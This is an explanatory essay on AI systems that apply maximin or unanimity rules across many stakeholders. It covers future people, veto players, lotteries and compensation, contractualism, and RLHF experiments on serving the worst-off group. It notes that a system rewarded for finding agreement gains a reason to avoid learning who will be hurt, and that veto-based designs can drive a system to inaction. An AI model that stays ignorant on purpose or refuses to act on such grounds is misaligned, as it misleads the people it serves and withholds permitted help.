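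A designer could instead list only people who will exist whatever the system does. Dee would then be off the list, and the new policy would pass. But large policies change who meets whom and which children they have, so almost nobody in the distant future would exist under every option. The system could ruin future people's lives without affecting anyone on its list. Giving people who are never born a utility of 0 doesn't work either, because there will always be such people, and the lowest utility could never rise above 0 however well everyone else was doing. A more promising compromise is to count a new person only if their life would be worse than not living. That would allow Dee's birth and forbid creating people whose lives would be that bad, but it wouldn't stop the system from giving future people lives barely worth living.

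Kosoy argues that future people should count only through the wishes of people who are alive when the AI starts. The AI can identify and learn about those people, and their support is enough to launch it. If they want future generations to do well, the AI will take that into account. The economist Stephen Marglin similarly considered it "axiomatic" in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members.

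Critics doubt that living people care enough about future generations. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which discount rates, which measure how much less people value later benefits than earlier ones, ranged from −6 percent to infinity. At the low end, people valued the future more than the present, and at the high end they gave it no value. The weight given to future generations would therefore depend on how designers measured the wishes of the living. Eckersley warns that learning only from existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present".

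The same approach leaves out anyone the AI might create. Kosoy acknowledged that a user's private utopia could contain low-status people whom the AI had made for the user to dominate. She agreed that this could be bad but still preferred such a future to extinction. Similarly, Baum notes that most Americans in one poll opposed a range of technologies for enhancing people. Whether enhanced people ever exist could depend on whether the designers give them standing in advance.

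Another participant worried about people who don't want to share power. Suppose 90 percent of today's users would let future people join later rounds of bargaining, and 10 percent would agree only if they kept their share of influence. If the bargaining was repeated often enough, almost all the power could end up with those who refused to share. Kosoy replied that the bargain would happen only once, so the 10 percent would keep about 10 percent of the power forever. She thought this was a reasonable concession in return for their support. The participant later withdrew much of the objection, because a first bargain among people who understood the problem should already deal with it. But future people would have to live with the 10 percent's permanent share without having had any part in that bargain.

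Listing future people directly would require someone to speak for them. Baum suggests proxies, people who try to describe what those who can't take part would want, and notes that designers would have to decide who gets this role. If the AI maximized the sum of utilities, the number of future people each proxy represented could matter a great deal. Maximin would instead give the most influence to the proxy who forecast the worst outcome for any one person, even if that person would live a thousand years from now.

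## Does a longer list lead to inaction?

If every listed person can refuse an action that makes them worse off, each person added to the list is another who might refuse. With enough people, an AI system might be unable to do anything. Under maximin on gains over doing nothing, a longer list can provably make action harder but never easier. How much harder depends on how much people's interests conflict and whether the system can use lotteries or payments.

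### Why a new person can only remove options

Let gᵢ(a) be person i's gain from action a compared with doing nothing. Person i accepts an action if gᵢ(a) is at least 0, and the acceptable set contains the actions that everyone on the list accepts. Adding Dee to the list can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, because everyone else must still accept each action in it. Doing nothing always remains in the set because everyone's gain from it is 0.

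Let V be the highest minimum gain that the system can achieve. Adding Dee's gain to the list either lowers each action's minimum or leaves it unchanged, so V also falls or stays the same, though it can't go below 0. All of this remains true if the system can choose lotteries and people judge them by their expected gains.

In the first example, no single plan benefits all three of Ann, Ben and Cal. But a lottery with a 20 percent chance of plan B and an 80 percent chance of plan C gives them expected gains of 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8, so V is 0.8. Suppose the list also includes Dee, who always wants the opposite of what Ann wants and so loses a point under plans A and C. Any lottery that gives Ann an expected gain then gives Dee an equal expected loss, so V falls to 0.

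### When the best lowest gain is zero

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives an exact condition for this. Give each person a weight of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. An action's weighted gain is the sum of everyone's gains multiplied by their weights. If there are finitely many actions and the system can use lotteries, then

V = max over lotteries of [lowest expected gain] = min over weightings of [highest weighted gain of any action]

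Doing nothing has a weighted gain of 0 under every weighting. So V is 0 exactly when, under some weighting, no action has a positive weighted gain.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose such a weighting exists, so that no action has a positive weighted gain. A lottery's weighted gain is an average of its actions' weighted gains, so it can't be positive either. But it would be positive if everyone expected to gain from the lottery. So under any lottery, at least one person expects no gain.

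For the other direction, we can treat each lottery as a point whose coordinates are people's expected gains. These points form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays inside it. If V is 0, the set doesn't overlap with the region where everybody gains, which is also convex. A flat boundary can separate two convex sets that don't overlap, and its slope gives the weights.

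In the example with Dee, we can give Ann and Dee a weight of one half each, so that every plan has a weighted gain of 0. Two people with exactly opposed utilities are always enough to bring V down to 0, however many others are on the list and however much they would gain.

The system can still act. Plan B leaves Ann and Dee where they are and gives Ben and Cal four points each, so it is acceptable, and leximin on gains still selects it. The system has to do nothing only if it can't help anyone without making someone else worse off. A related theorem shows that this happens exactly when some weighting gives *every* person a weight above 0 and still gives no action a positive weighted gain. The example has no such weighting, because plan B has a positive weighted gain whenever Ben or Cal has a weight above 0. If Ben and Cal each had an exact opponent too, equal weights would meet the condition,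 and the system couldn't help anyone on the list.

### How quickly the options run out

A simple model shows how fast the set of acceptable actions can shrink. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions besides doing nothing, and each action has a 0.9 chance of being harmless to any given person, independently of its effect on everyone else. The chance that an action is harmless to all n people is then 0.9ⁿ. The table gives the expected number of acceptable actions for per-person chances of 0.9 and 0.99.

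| People on the list | Acceptable actions, chance 0.9 | Acceptable actions, chance 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 904 |
| 50 | 5 | 605 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 366 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.04 |

At 0.9, each new person removes a tenth of the remaining actions on average. With 100 people, there is less than a 3 percent chance that any action is left. The system would need about 38,000 actions to expect one that nobody refused, and with 200 people it would need about 1.4 billion. If each action were ten times less likely to hurt a given person, the list could include about ten times as many people, but the options would still run out as more were added.

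The model's main weakness is that it assumes a plan affects each person independently. People often gain or lose for the same reasons, as when construction noise disturbs a whole street. Suppose the 100 people belong to five groups whose members always agree with one another. About 590 of the 1,000 actions then remain acceptable, and adding more members to the same groups removes none of them. Conflicting interests, however, rule out more actions. If two people want the same house, the system can't give it to either without disappointing the other. Satisfying two people with conflicting interests can therefore be harder than satisfying a thousand people with similar interests.

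### Veto players

Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A new policy has to be one that every veto player prefers to the status quo. In the paper's simplified picture of American government, the House and the Senate can agree on a new policy by themselves, but when the President is also a veto player, there is no policy that all three prefer to the status quo.

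Tsebelis also shows when a new veto player makes no difference. Suppose policies are points on a line, the status quo is at 12, and everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Ann's ideal is 2 and Ben's is 8, so both accept anything from 4 to 12. Cal's ideal is 5, and he accepts all of these policies too, as would a thousand other people with ideals between 2 and 8. In Tsebelis's terms, Ann and Ben "absorb" these people. But a person whose ideal is 13 accepts only policies from 12 to 14, so adding that one person leaves only the status quo. Ann and Ben also absorb Cal if his gain from every action is at least a weighted average of theirs, because he then never objects to anything they both accept.

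On this theory, the distance between veto players can matter more than their number. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) tested the theory using labor laws in Western Europe. Later studies had mixed results. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) was a larger test, covering about 5,600 social and economic reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. It measured the ideological distance between each government's most extreme parties and counted the reforms each government introduced.

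They found no significant effect across all governments, but they did find one in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. The predicted number of reforms in these cabinets fell from about 21 to 14 a year as the distance between the parties rose from its lowest to its highest value. This makes sense because a minimal winning cabinet needs the agreement of every governing party but no votes from outside. An oversized coalition can pass a law without one of its members, and a minority government needs outside votes.

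The most divided of these coalitions still introduced two-thirds as many reforms as the most united. This offers only limited reassurance about a long stakeholder list, because a coalition has only a few parties, which choose their partners and can trade concessions on one issue for support on another. Nobody chooses the people affected by an AI system for their ability to get along. The study also counted reforms without measuring how far each one went, so compromise may have weakened some of them without this showing in the results.

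Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced about 25 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank. We would expect this if a worse status quo gives people more to gain from change.

### Levels instead of gains

If maximin compares levels of utility, the highest minimum the system can achieve also falls or stays the same as the list grows, but a lower minimum no longer favors doing nothing. Suppose Dee has a utility of 0 if the system does nothing, and a plan would raise her to 1 by lowering Cal from 8 to 3. Adding Dee to the list leads the system to carry out the plan instead of doing nothing, because the plan raises the lowest utility from 0 to 1.

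The result is different if Dee will be at 0 whatever the system does. Every action that pushes nobody below 0 then has a lowest utility of 0, so all such actions tie. Maximin gives the system no reason to cure Ann, Ben and Cal of an illness rather than do nothing, or to do nothing rather than lower all three to 0. A long list may well contain somebody whose position the system can't improve, so designers who apply maximin to levels need leximin, or something like it, to break the ties.

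### Coin tosses and payments

The proof that V can only fall covers lotteries too, but some lists still have acceptable lotteries after every individual action has been ruled out. Suppose the system can carry out action A, which raises Ann's utility by 5 and lowers Ben's by 1, or action B, which lowers Ann's by 1 and raises Ben's by 5. Ben blocks A and Ann blocks B. If the system tosses a coin to choose between A and B, Ann and Ben each have an expected gain of 2.

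If we add Cal, who loses 3 under either action, the coin toss gives the three of them 2, 2 and −3, so Cal blocks it. Changing the odds doesn't help him, because he loses 3 whichever way the coin lands.

Compensation can solve this. Both actions have a total gain of 1, since 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. If the system carries out A, Ann can give Ben 1 point and Cal 3 and still be a point better off. When people can transfer utility to one another point for point, they can make an action acceptable exactly when its total gain isn't negative. Requiring that nobody lose then permits the same actions as requiring that total utility be at least as high as if the system did nothing, except that the winners have to compensate the losers.

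Payments also change what happens when the list grows. If Dee joins and would lose 2, the total falls to −1 and no payments can make the plan acceptable to everyone. But if she would gain 2, she can pay some of that to the others, which can make a plan acceptable that wasn't before. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed a fixed set of actions, because her payments are new actions.

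People can rarely transfer utility so easily. If administration uses up a fifth of every transfer, Ann has to give up all 5 of her points for Ben and Cal to get the 4 they need, and the plan fails if the loss is any larger. Money is also worth more to some people than to others, and it can't compensate someone for dying.

The system also has to know how much people would lose. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where what the decision is worth to each person is known only to that person. If these values are independent, the chance that the group goes ahead when it is efficient to do so approaches zero as the group grows.

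For example, suppose a plan gives each of 100 people either a gain of 3 or a loss of 1, with equal chances, and nobody else can check which. The total gain is about 100, and the winners could compensate the losers by paying about a point each. But a winner who pretends to be a loser receives a point instead of paying one. In a group of three, that lie might stop the plan, so the winner has a reason to be honest. In a group of 100, one lie hardly affects whether the plan goes ahead, so every winner has a reason to claim a loss, and if they all do, nobody is left to pay. An AI system could do better if it could estimate people's losses from other evidence, but the theorem excludes this by assuming independent private values.

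### Does consent to a lottery survive the result?

Ann and Ben both benefit from the coin toss between A and B only if they judge it before the coin lands. Afterwards, one of them is a point worse off than if the system had done nothing. If nobody may actually end up below that baseline, a lottery is acceptable only when each of its possible outcomes is, so a coin toss between two blocked actions is also blocked.

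The same disagreement divides philosophers who defend contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is right if it is justifiable to every person. Under contractualism, an objection fails if the alternative would give somebody else a stronger one, so nobody has a veto. Ex ante contractualists think a person can object only to the expected harm they face before the outcome is known. Ex post contractualists think someone who will foreseeably be harmed has an objection based on the full harm, even if nobody yet knows who it will be.

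*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected utility of 9.99 for every child, compared with 8 for the safe one. Frick, who defends the ex ante view, would choose the risky vaccine, since the doctors could truthfully tell each child's family that they had done what was best for that child. But about 1,000 children would die, and each would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralyzed leg, so the ex post view favors the safe vaccine.

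Rüger finds Frick's argument appealing but rejects it because it makes the right choice depend on what the doctors happen to know. He imagines another vaccine that protects every child except 1,000 with a particular gene, who die. If the doctors know which children have the gene, ex ante contractualism favors the vaccine that paralyzes a leg, because the 1,000 have the strongest objection. If a computer failure erases the names, every child again has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving, and the ex ante view favors the gene-dependent vaccine. The same number of children die whether or not the names are known, so it is hard to see why erasing them should make the vaccine easier to justify.

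Better information can therefore remove options for a system that needs everyone's agreement. Suppose the safe vaccine is already in use, so it is the baseline. Before any tests, each child expects to gain 1.99 from a switch to the gene-dependent vaccine. After the tests, 1,000 of them expect to lose 8, so they refuse. If the system can give those children the safe vaccine and everyone else the gene-dependent one, the tests are useful. But many policies, such as building a dam, can't differ from person to person. In those cases, rewarding a system for finding agreement also gives it a reason not to find out who will be hurt.

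*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests a position between the two views. It discounts people's objections based on their objective risk, not on what anyone knows. A child with the gene has a full objection even if nobody can identify her, while a fair coin toss still gives both people a real chance. This would remove the advantage of staying ignorant. But the system would have to judge how much a harm depends on real chance, and most harms depend partly on facts that someone could have discovered.

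The ex post view becomes more restrictive as the list grows. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) proposes that a harm is foreseeable once each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n, because one of them can then be expected to suffer it. With 10,000 people, the threshold is one in 10,000, and with ten million it is one in ten million. (He also describes the threshold as the point where the chance that somebody is harmed is near one. If the risks are independent, the chance at 1/n is only about 63 percent, so a rule that required near certainty would allow somewhat larger risks.)

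Endörfer applies this to air travel. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be injured. A simple ex post view would require banning flying, because a severe injury is far worse than missing a flight. An ex ante view would permit flying, because each person's tiny risk is a weaker objection to flying than the loss of flights is to a ban.

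A system that gave everyone a veto would ban flying on either view. Even a tiny risk leaves a person slightly worse off on average if they get nothing in return. The airlines could make up for this by paying each person under the flight paths one-millionth of the amount that would make up for an injury. But if debris then took a farmer's arm, he would have no claim to anything more on the ex ante view. Endörfer considers this callous and argues that people who are injured should be compensated for the harm itself. He thinks the ex post view can explain why, and that allowing compensation makes the view less restrictive than its critics claim.

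*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes the choice as a dilemma. Ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks of most public policies, while a fully ex ante view may be no different from adding up gains and losses. When everyone faces the same odds, as in the vaccine example, each person's expected gain equals the average gain, so a veto based on expected gains blocks exactly the policies that lower the total.

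Repetition reduces the conflict between the two views but doesn't remove it. If the system makes ten choices like the one between A and B, with a separate coin toss for each, Ann and Ben each expect to gain 20 in total and have only about a 1 percent chance of ending up below the baseline. But if a million pairs of people each go through ten tosses of their own, about 21,000 people will still end up below the baseline.

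### Soft minimums and small losses

Another way to avoid inaction is to let large benefits outweigh small losses. A soft minimum gives most weight to whoever gains least but still takes account of everybody else. One version scores an action by

S = −(1/k) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(−kgᵢ)]

where n is the number of people and k sets how closely the score follows the true minimum. Doing nothing scores 0. If one person loses a point and m others gain a point each, the score is positive when m is greater than e^k. That takes 3 winners at k = 1, 149 at k = 5 and 22,027 at k = 10.

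Under this rule, a longer list can make the system more willing to act, because each added person who gains raises the score. Serious losses are still hard to outweigh. At k = 1, a plan that costs one person 10 points needs more than 22,000 winners, however much each of them gains. But a designer has to choose k and decide how large a point is for each person, which brings back the problem of comparing gains.

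A simpler change is to allow an action as long as nobody loses more than a small amount, say a hundredth of a point. Anyone can still veto a larger loss. In the 1,000-action model, if the tolerance raises the chance that a person accepts an action from 0.9 to 0.99, a list of 100 people leaves 366 actions instead of practically none. The acceptable set still shrinks as the list grows, but more slowly, because everyone on the list must still accept an action.

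Small losses can also add up. If 1,000 permitted actions each take a hundredth of a point from Ann, she loses 10 points. To prevent this, designers could limit each person's total loss over a year or a lifetime instead of the loss from each action. They would also need to compare the total gain with the total loss. Otherwise, the system could take a hundredth of a point from each of a million people to give one person a single point.

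### Is doing nothing a neutral baseline?

The proof assumes that the system can do nothing and that doing nothing counts as 0 for everyone. This treats whatever would happen without the system as acceptable to everyone. Suppose Dee will die of a disease that the system could cure, but the cure would slightly reduce the value of Ben's shares in a drug company. Letting Dee die counts as 0 for her, and Ben can block the cure because he would lose slightly from it. Tsebelis similarly points out that in politics, whether it is good for a policy to be hard to change depends on whether the policy itself is good.

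Defenders of doing nothing as a baseline can appeal to the common moral view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that this view has its own problem, because it implies that people should do as little as possible. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg, and so who is born. The people born as a result will cause some fatal accidents, and other accidents will be avoided because the people who would have caused them were never born. The driver has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents. But if the reasons against causing a death are stronger than the reasons for preventing one, the driver should stay at home. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything anyone does.

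MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as a reason to reconsider the moral view behind it. An AI system that had to avoid every foreseeable death would face the same problem, since almost any action eventually leads to some death. A guarantee based on expected gains is less vulnerable to this problem. If the system can't tell whether an action will help or harm a particular person in the distant future, the expected benefits and harms to that person cancel out, so nobody has a reason to refuse the action.

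MacAskill and Mogensen consider a reply of this kind to their own argument but ultimately find it unconvincing. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) develops another version, which treats behavior differently if it doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Even if the reply works for human drivers, it relies on not knowing who can expect to lose. A system that could forecast further ahead would identify more of these people, just as the genetic tests did in the vaccine example.

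MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is to give much more weight to helping people, especially those in the distant future. The expected benefits of some actions would then outweigh their unintended harms. A designer who accepted this would have to give up the idea that doing nothing is always permissible.

The baseline can also be too low to protect people. Once an AI system runs a city's power grid, shutting it down hurts everybody. If a shutdown would lower each resident's utility by 50 points, a plan that leaves Ann 40 points worse off than normal service still leaves her 10 points above the shutdown baseline, so she can't block it. The more people depend on the system, the less a veto measured from shutdown protects them, however long the list is. Designers could use normal service as the baseline instead. Ann could then block the plan, but anyone who benefits from the present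 service could also block changes that would improve it for others.

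## What happens when systems are built this way?

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether maximin training serves the worst-off better than ordinary training does, and better than doing nothing, which for a language model means keeping the reference model. They apply the rule to groups of people instead of individuals, and in most of the experiments software simulates the people.

### Training for the group with the lowest score

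Chakraborty and colleagues begin by sorting people into groups. They start with a fixed number of reward models, assign each person to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle. They then look for the language model π that achieves

max over π of [ min over u of E(r_u | π) − β × KL(π, π_ref) ]

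Here r_u is group u's reward model, and E(r_u | π) is the average score it gives to π's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref. It is 0 if they haven't moved, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In each round of training, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The group can change from one round to the next.

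They also prove that using a single reward model for everyone must leave some groups badly served. The proof compares the resulting language model with one trained for a particular group alone, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's tastes become more unusual and its share of the data falls. But when groups want different things, any single language model, including one trained by maximin, will serve some group worse than that group's own model would, so the theorem doesn't show that maximin is the best way to train a shared model.

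In a first experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, 80 percent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while maximin produced short positive ones. A review can easily be both positive and short, so neither group had to give anything up. In a simulation of a delivery vehicle on a grid, maximin produced a route meant to serve two groups instead of only one.

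The main experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and groups whose wishes conflicted. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a separate instruction for each group. In one pair, the first group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the second wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other pairs contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly, funny answers with unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 annotators, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The sorting procedure put all of them in the right group after four rounds.

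In the experiment, a single reward model predicted a group's choices much less accurately when that group was a small minority. With equal numbers of "elementary" and "PhD" annotators, it correctly predicted 66.8 percent of the "elementary" group's choices and 70.4 percent of the "PhD" group's. With ten "elementary" annotators for every "PhD" one, it correctly predicted 71.6 percent of the majority's choices and 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

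Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and tested them on 50 prompts. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answer beat the original Tulu2-7B's from each group's point of view. The table gives these win rates in percent, with the majority group listed first.

| Pair of groups | Maximin | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, PhD | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
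| Concise, informative | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| Friendly, unfriendly | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

Maximin did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than the ten-to-one model. But the two models appear to differ in their data as well as their rule, because the 60 annotators behind the maximin model were split evenly between the groups. The single reward model trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison. Compared with that model, maximin raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by 7 points, so the consistent direction of the three differences is more persuasive than their size.

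Maximin also did better for the majority than the ten-to-one model, which had learned mostly from the majority's choices. Giving priority to the minority can't explain that. The reason may be that a reward model fitted to one group predicts that group's choices better than a model fitted to both. If so, a developer who fitted separate models and maximized their average score might see much of the same improvement. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from maximin itself.

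### When the reference model is the best available

Chakraborty and colleagues compare groups by their raw reward scores, each of which contains an arbitrary constant. A developer could remove the constants by measuring each group's gain over the reference model and maximizing the smallest gain. But if two groups are exactly opposed, training would then change nothing, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other.

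If group 1 gains *g* on average from some model, group 2 gains −*g*, so the lower of the two gains is at most 0. The penalty for leaving the reference model then lowers the score. The reference model has gains of 0 and no penalty, so it scores 0, and every other model scores less.

For example, suppose the reference model gives answers x and y equally often, group 1 prefers x by two points, and group 2 prefers y by two points. Raising the probability of x to 75 percent gives group 1 half a point and takes half a point from group 2. The lowest gain falls from 0 to −0.5, and the penalty lowers the objective further.

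With raw scores, the result depends on the arbitrary constants. In the earlier example, group 1 scored x at 3 and y at 1, and group 2 scored them at 0 and 2, so the reference model's averages are 2 and 1. If the penalty is small, maximin shifts the model toward y until it gives x a quarter of the time and both groups average 1.5. Adding 5 to group 2's scores makes the model shift toward x instead.

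Groups rarely disagree about everything, and even the "elementary" and "PhD" annotators agreed fairly often. If they had disagreed about every pair of answers, each correct prediction for one group would have been wrong for the other, so the reward model's accuracy rates for the two groups would have added up to 100 percent. With groups of equal size, the rates added up to about 137 percent. If both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 percent of them.

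The minimax theorem extends the result to longer lists. Training leaves the reference model unchanged exactly when the groups can be weighted so that their gains cancel on every possible answer. If no weights do this, some change to the model benefits every group, and a small enough step toward it always brings gains larger than the penalty, because halving the step halves the gains but cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

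The chance that some change benefits every group depends on the number of questions as well as the number of groups. Suppose each question has four possible answers and each group's tastes are random, with any pattern of tastes as likely as its opposite. A standard result in geometric probability then gives this chance.

| Groups | One question | Two questions | Ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
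| 5 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 3% | 100% |

With only one question, a longer list of groups quickly leads to inaction. More questions help because groups care about some more than others, so the model can offset a group's small loss on one question with a larger gain on another. Suppose a detailed answer to a medical question raises group 1's utility by four points and lowers group 2's by one, and a detailed answer to a legal question does the reverse. A model that gives detailed answers to both gains each group an average of 1.5 points per question.

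A language model that answers thousands of different questions is therefore unlikely to get stuck at the reference model because its list has a few dozen groups. The table doesn't show how much the worst-off group would gain, and with many groups the gain could be very small. Trading works only if the developer applies maximin to each group's average over all questions, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. A developer who applied it to each question separately would reject both detailed answers, because each leaves someone a point worse off.

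### Does the worst-off group gain?

Later researchers have tried other ways of training for the worst-off group. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues introduced group robust preference optimization. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes this method as training the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model, and giving more weight to groups with a higher loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts those choices.

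A group's loss is a questionable measure of its welfare. If the members of one group choose almost at random because they hardly care which answer they get, no model can predict their choices well. Their loss stays near 0.69, the value for predicting a coin toss, however good the answers are. A rule that always prioritizes the group with the highest loss could therefore direct most of the training toward people who have little at stake.

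An earlier paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. It used federated learning, in which each group keeps its own data and sends the central server only its scores. The groups were countries, and the data came from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A small version of Google's Gemma language model either predicted what share of people would choose each option or ranked the options by popularity. Each country's score measured how closely the model's answers matched a separate program's predictions of that country's opinions.

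They compared four rules for rewarding the model on each question. The server could use the lowest country score, the highest, the average, or an "adaptive" average that gives more weight to countries with low scores in the past. *APPA* uses the same approach with a revised adaptive rule. It adds two small models (Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B) and a second survey, whose groups are parts of the American population such as Protestants, Republicans and people in the South.

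Under the adaptive rule, the server updates a running record of each group's scores every round. A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When all groups have nearly equal scores, the server goes back to the plain average. Every group always has some influence, so the rule is closer to limited priority than to maximin.

The next table shows *APPA*'s ranking results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and placing popular options correctly raises a model's score more than placing unpopular ones correctly.

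| Groups and model | Worst group: before training | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule | Mean of all groups: average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.511 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.451 | 0.536 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.442 |
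| US groups, Gemma | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.499 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.424 | 0.428 | 0.450 |

The worst-off group did better under the minimum rule than under the average rule in all six cases, by between 0.003 and 0.061. The mean was lower under the minimum rule in three cases, by as much as 0.075 (up to about a seventh), and slightly higher in the other three.

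Srewa and colleagues report that their adaptive rule improves the worst group's score by up to 28 percent over averaging. That figure matches the first row, where the worst country scores 0.461 under the adaptive rule and 0.359 under averaging. But the worst country's score was 0.434 under the original model. It fell to 0.329 when the researchers trained that model on the most common answer to each question, before they applied any of the three rules. All three rules then raised the score, but only the adaptive rule raised it above the original, by 6 percent. Averaging recovered less than a third of the loss. The minimum rule recovered most of it, so even a procedure that uses a rule meant to protect the worst-off can serve them slightly worse than the original model did.

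The results for predicting shares are less favorable to the minimum rule. With Gemma, the worst country scored 0.808 under the minimum rule and 0.812 under the average rule. The mean country scored only about 0.03 more than the worst one, so the rule had little inequality to correct. With Llama, the average rule was also slightly better for the worst group on both surveys.

The rules also rank differently in the two papers, which used the same base model and the same international survey but somewhat different training settings. The average rule came first in the 2025 results, where the worst country scored 0.47 under it, 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.44 under the minimum rule, but it came last in the later results. (The text of the 2025 paper gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as 0.61, but its table lists 0.61 as that rule's mean and 0.45 as its minimum.) Neither paper's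 tables include margins of error, so it is hard to tell which of these differences would appear again if the experiments were repeated.

A model trained to raise the lowest score can end up with a lower minimum than one trained on an average. By definition, the maximin model has the highest possible minimum, so training must have failed to find it. One reason may be that learning from one group at a time discards what the model could have learned from the others, as Srewa and colleagues argue. Another may be that the training and the test measure different things. During training, the server takes the lowest group score on each question, so a group's high score on one question can't make up for its low score on another. In the test it can, because the test averages each group's scores over all questions before taking the lowest average.

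These results count against a particular training method more than against the goal. A developer who wants the worst group's score to be as high as possible might get closer to that by training on a weighted average and adjusting the weights during training. They would still have to check the worst group's score directly. Srewa and colleagues also report an index of how equal the groups' scores are, but it reaches its maximum whenever all groups have the same score, even a bad one.

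Their surveys also test only mild conflict between groups. In the 2025 paper, Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the international survey may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups, and suggest trying more adversarial preferences. If 60 percent of people in one country agree with a statement and 40 percent in another do, a prediction of 50 percent is fairly close to both. There is no such compromise when one group wants an assistant to answer a question and another wants it to refuse.

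### Different answers for different people

So far, all groups have shared one model that has no information about which group a user belongs to. With that information, the model may not have to favor one group over another. Suppose two equally large groups each get a utility of 1 from their favorite answer and 0 from the other group's. Any fixed mixture of the two answers gives an average utility of one half, so maximin can't give the worst-off group more than that. A model that can identify each user's group can give everyone a utility of 1.

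*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies models of this kind. The paper measures how well a model serves a group by the model's distortion for that group, which is the group's average utility under the best fixed mixture of answers for it, divided by the group's average utility under the model. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80 percent of the average utility that the best fixed mixture would give it. Both the model and the mixture have to stay within a set distance of the reference model.

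Some distortion is unavoidable when developers have only one comparison per person, because comparisons show which answer people prefer more reliably than how much they prefer it. Brodkey and colleagues build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about the whole population. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and *c* measures how consistently people choose the answer they like better, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

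(c / 2) × (eᶜ + 1) / (eᶜ − 1)

The guarantee is about 1.08 at c = 1, 2.07 at c = 4 and 5 at c = 10, where a higher c means people choose more consistently. At c = 4, someone picks the best possible answer over the worst about 98 percent of the time. Greater consistency makes the guarantee worse because a person who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal whether the difference matters to them. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model against its strongest rival, achieves this guarantee in the limit of unlimited data. This favors existing methods as ways to serve the average, but the guarantee applies only to the population as a whole, and a small group could do far worse.

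Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that achieves the same guarantee for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. It keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixtures, with weights that depend on how each mixture has performed in comparisons. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the limit on how far the system can move from the reference model allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

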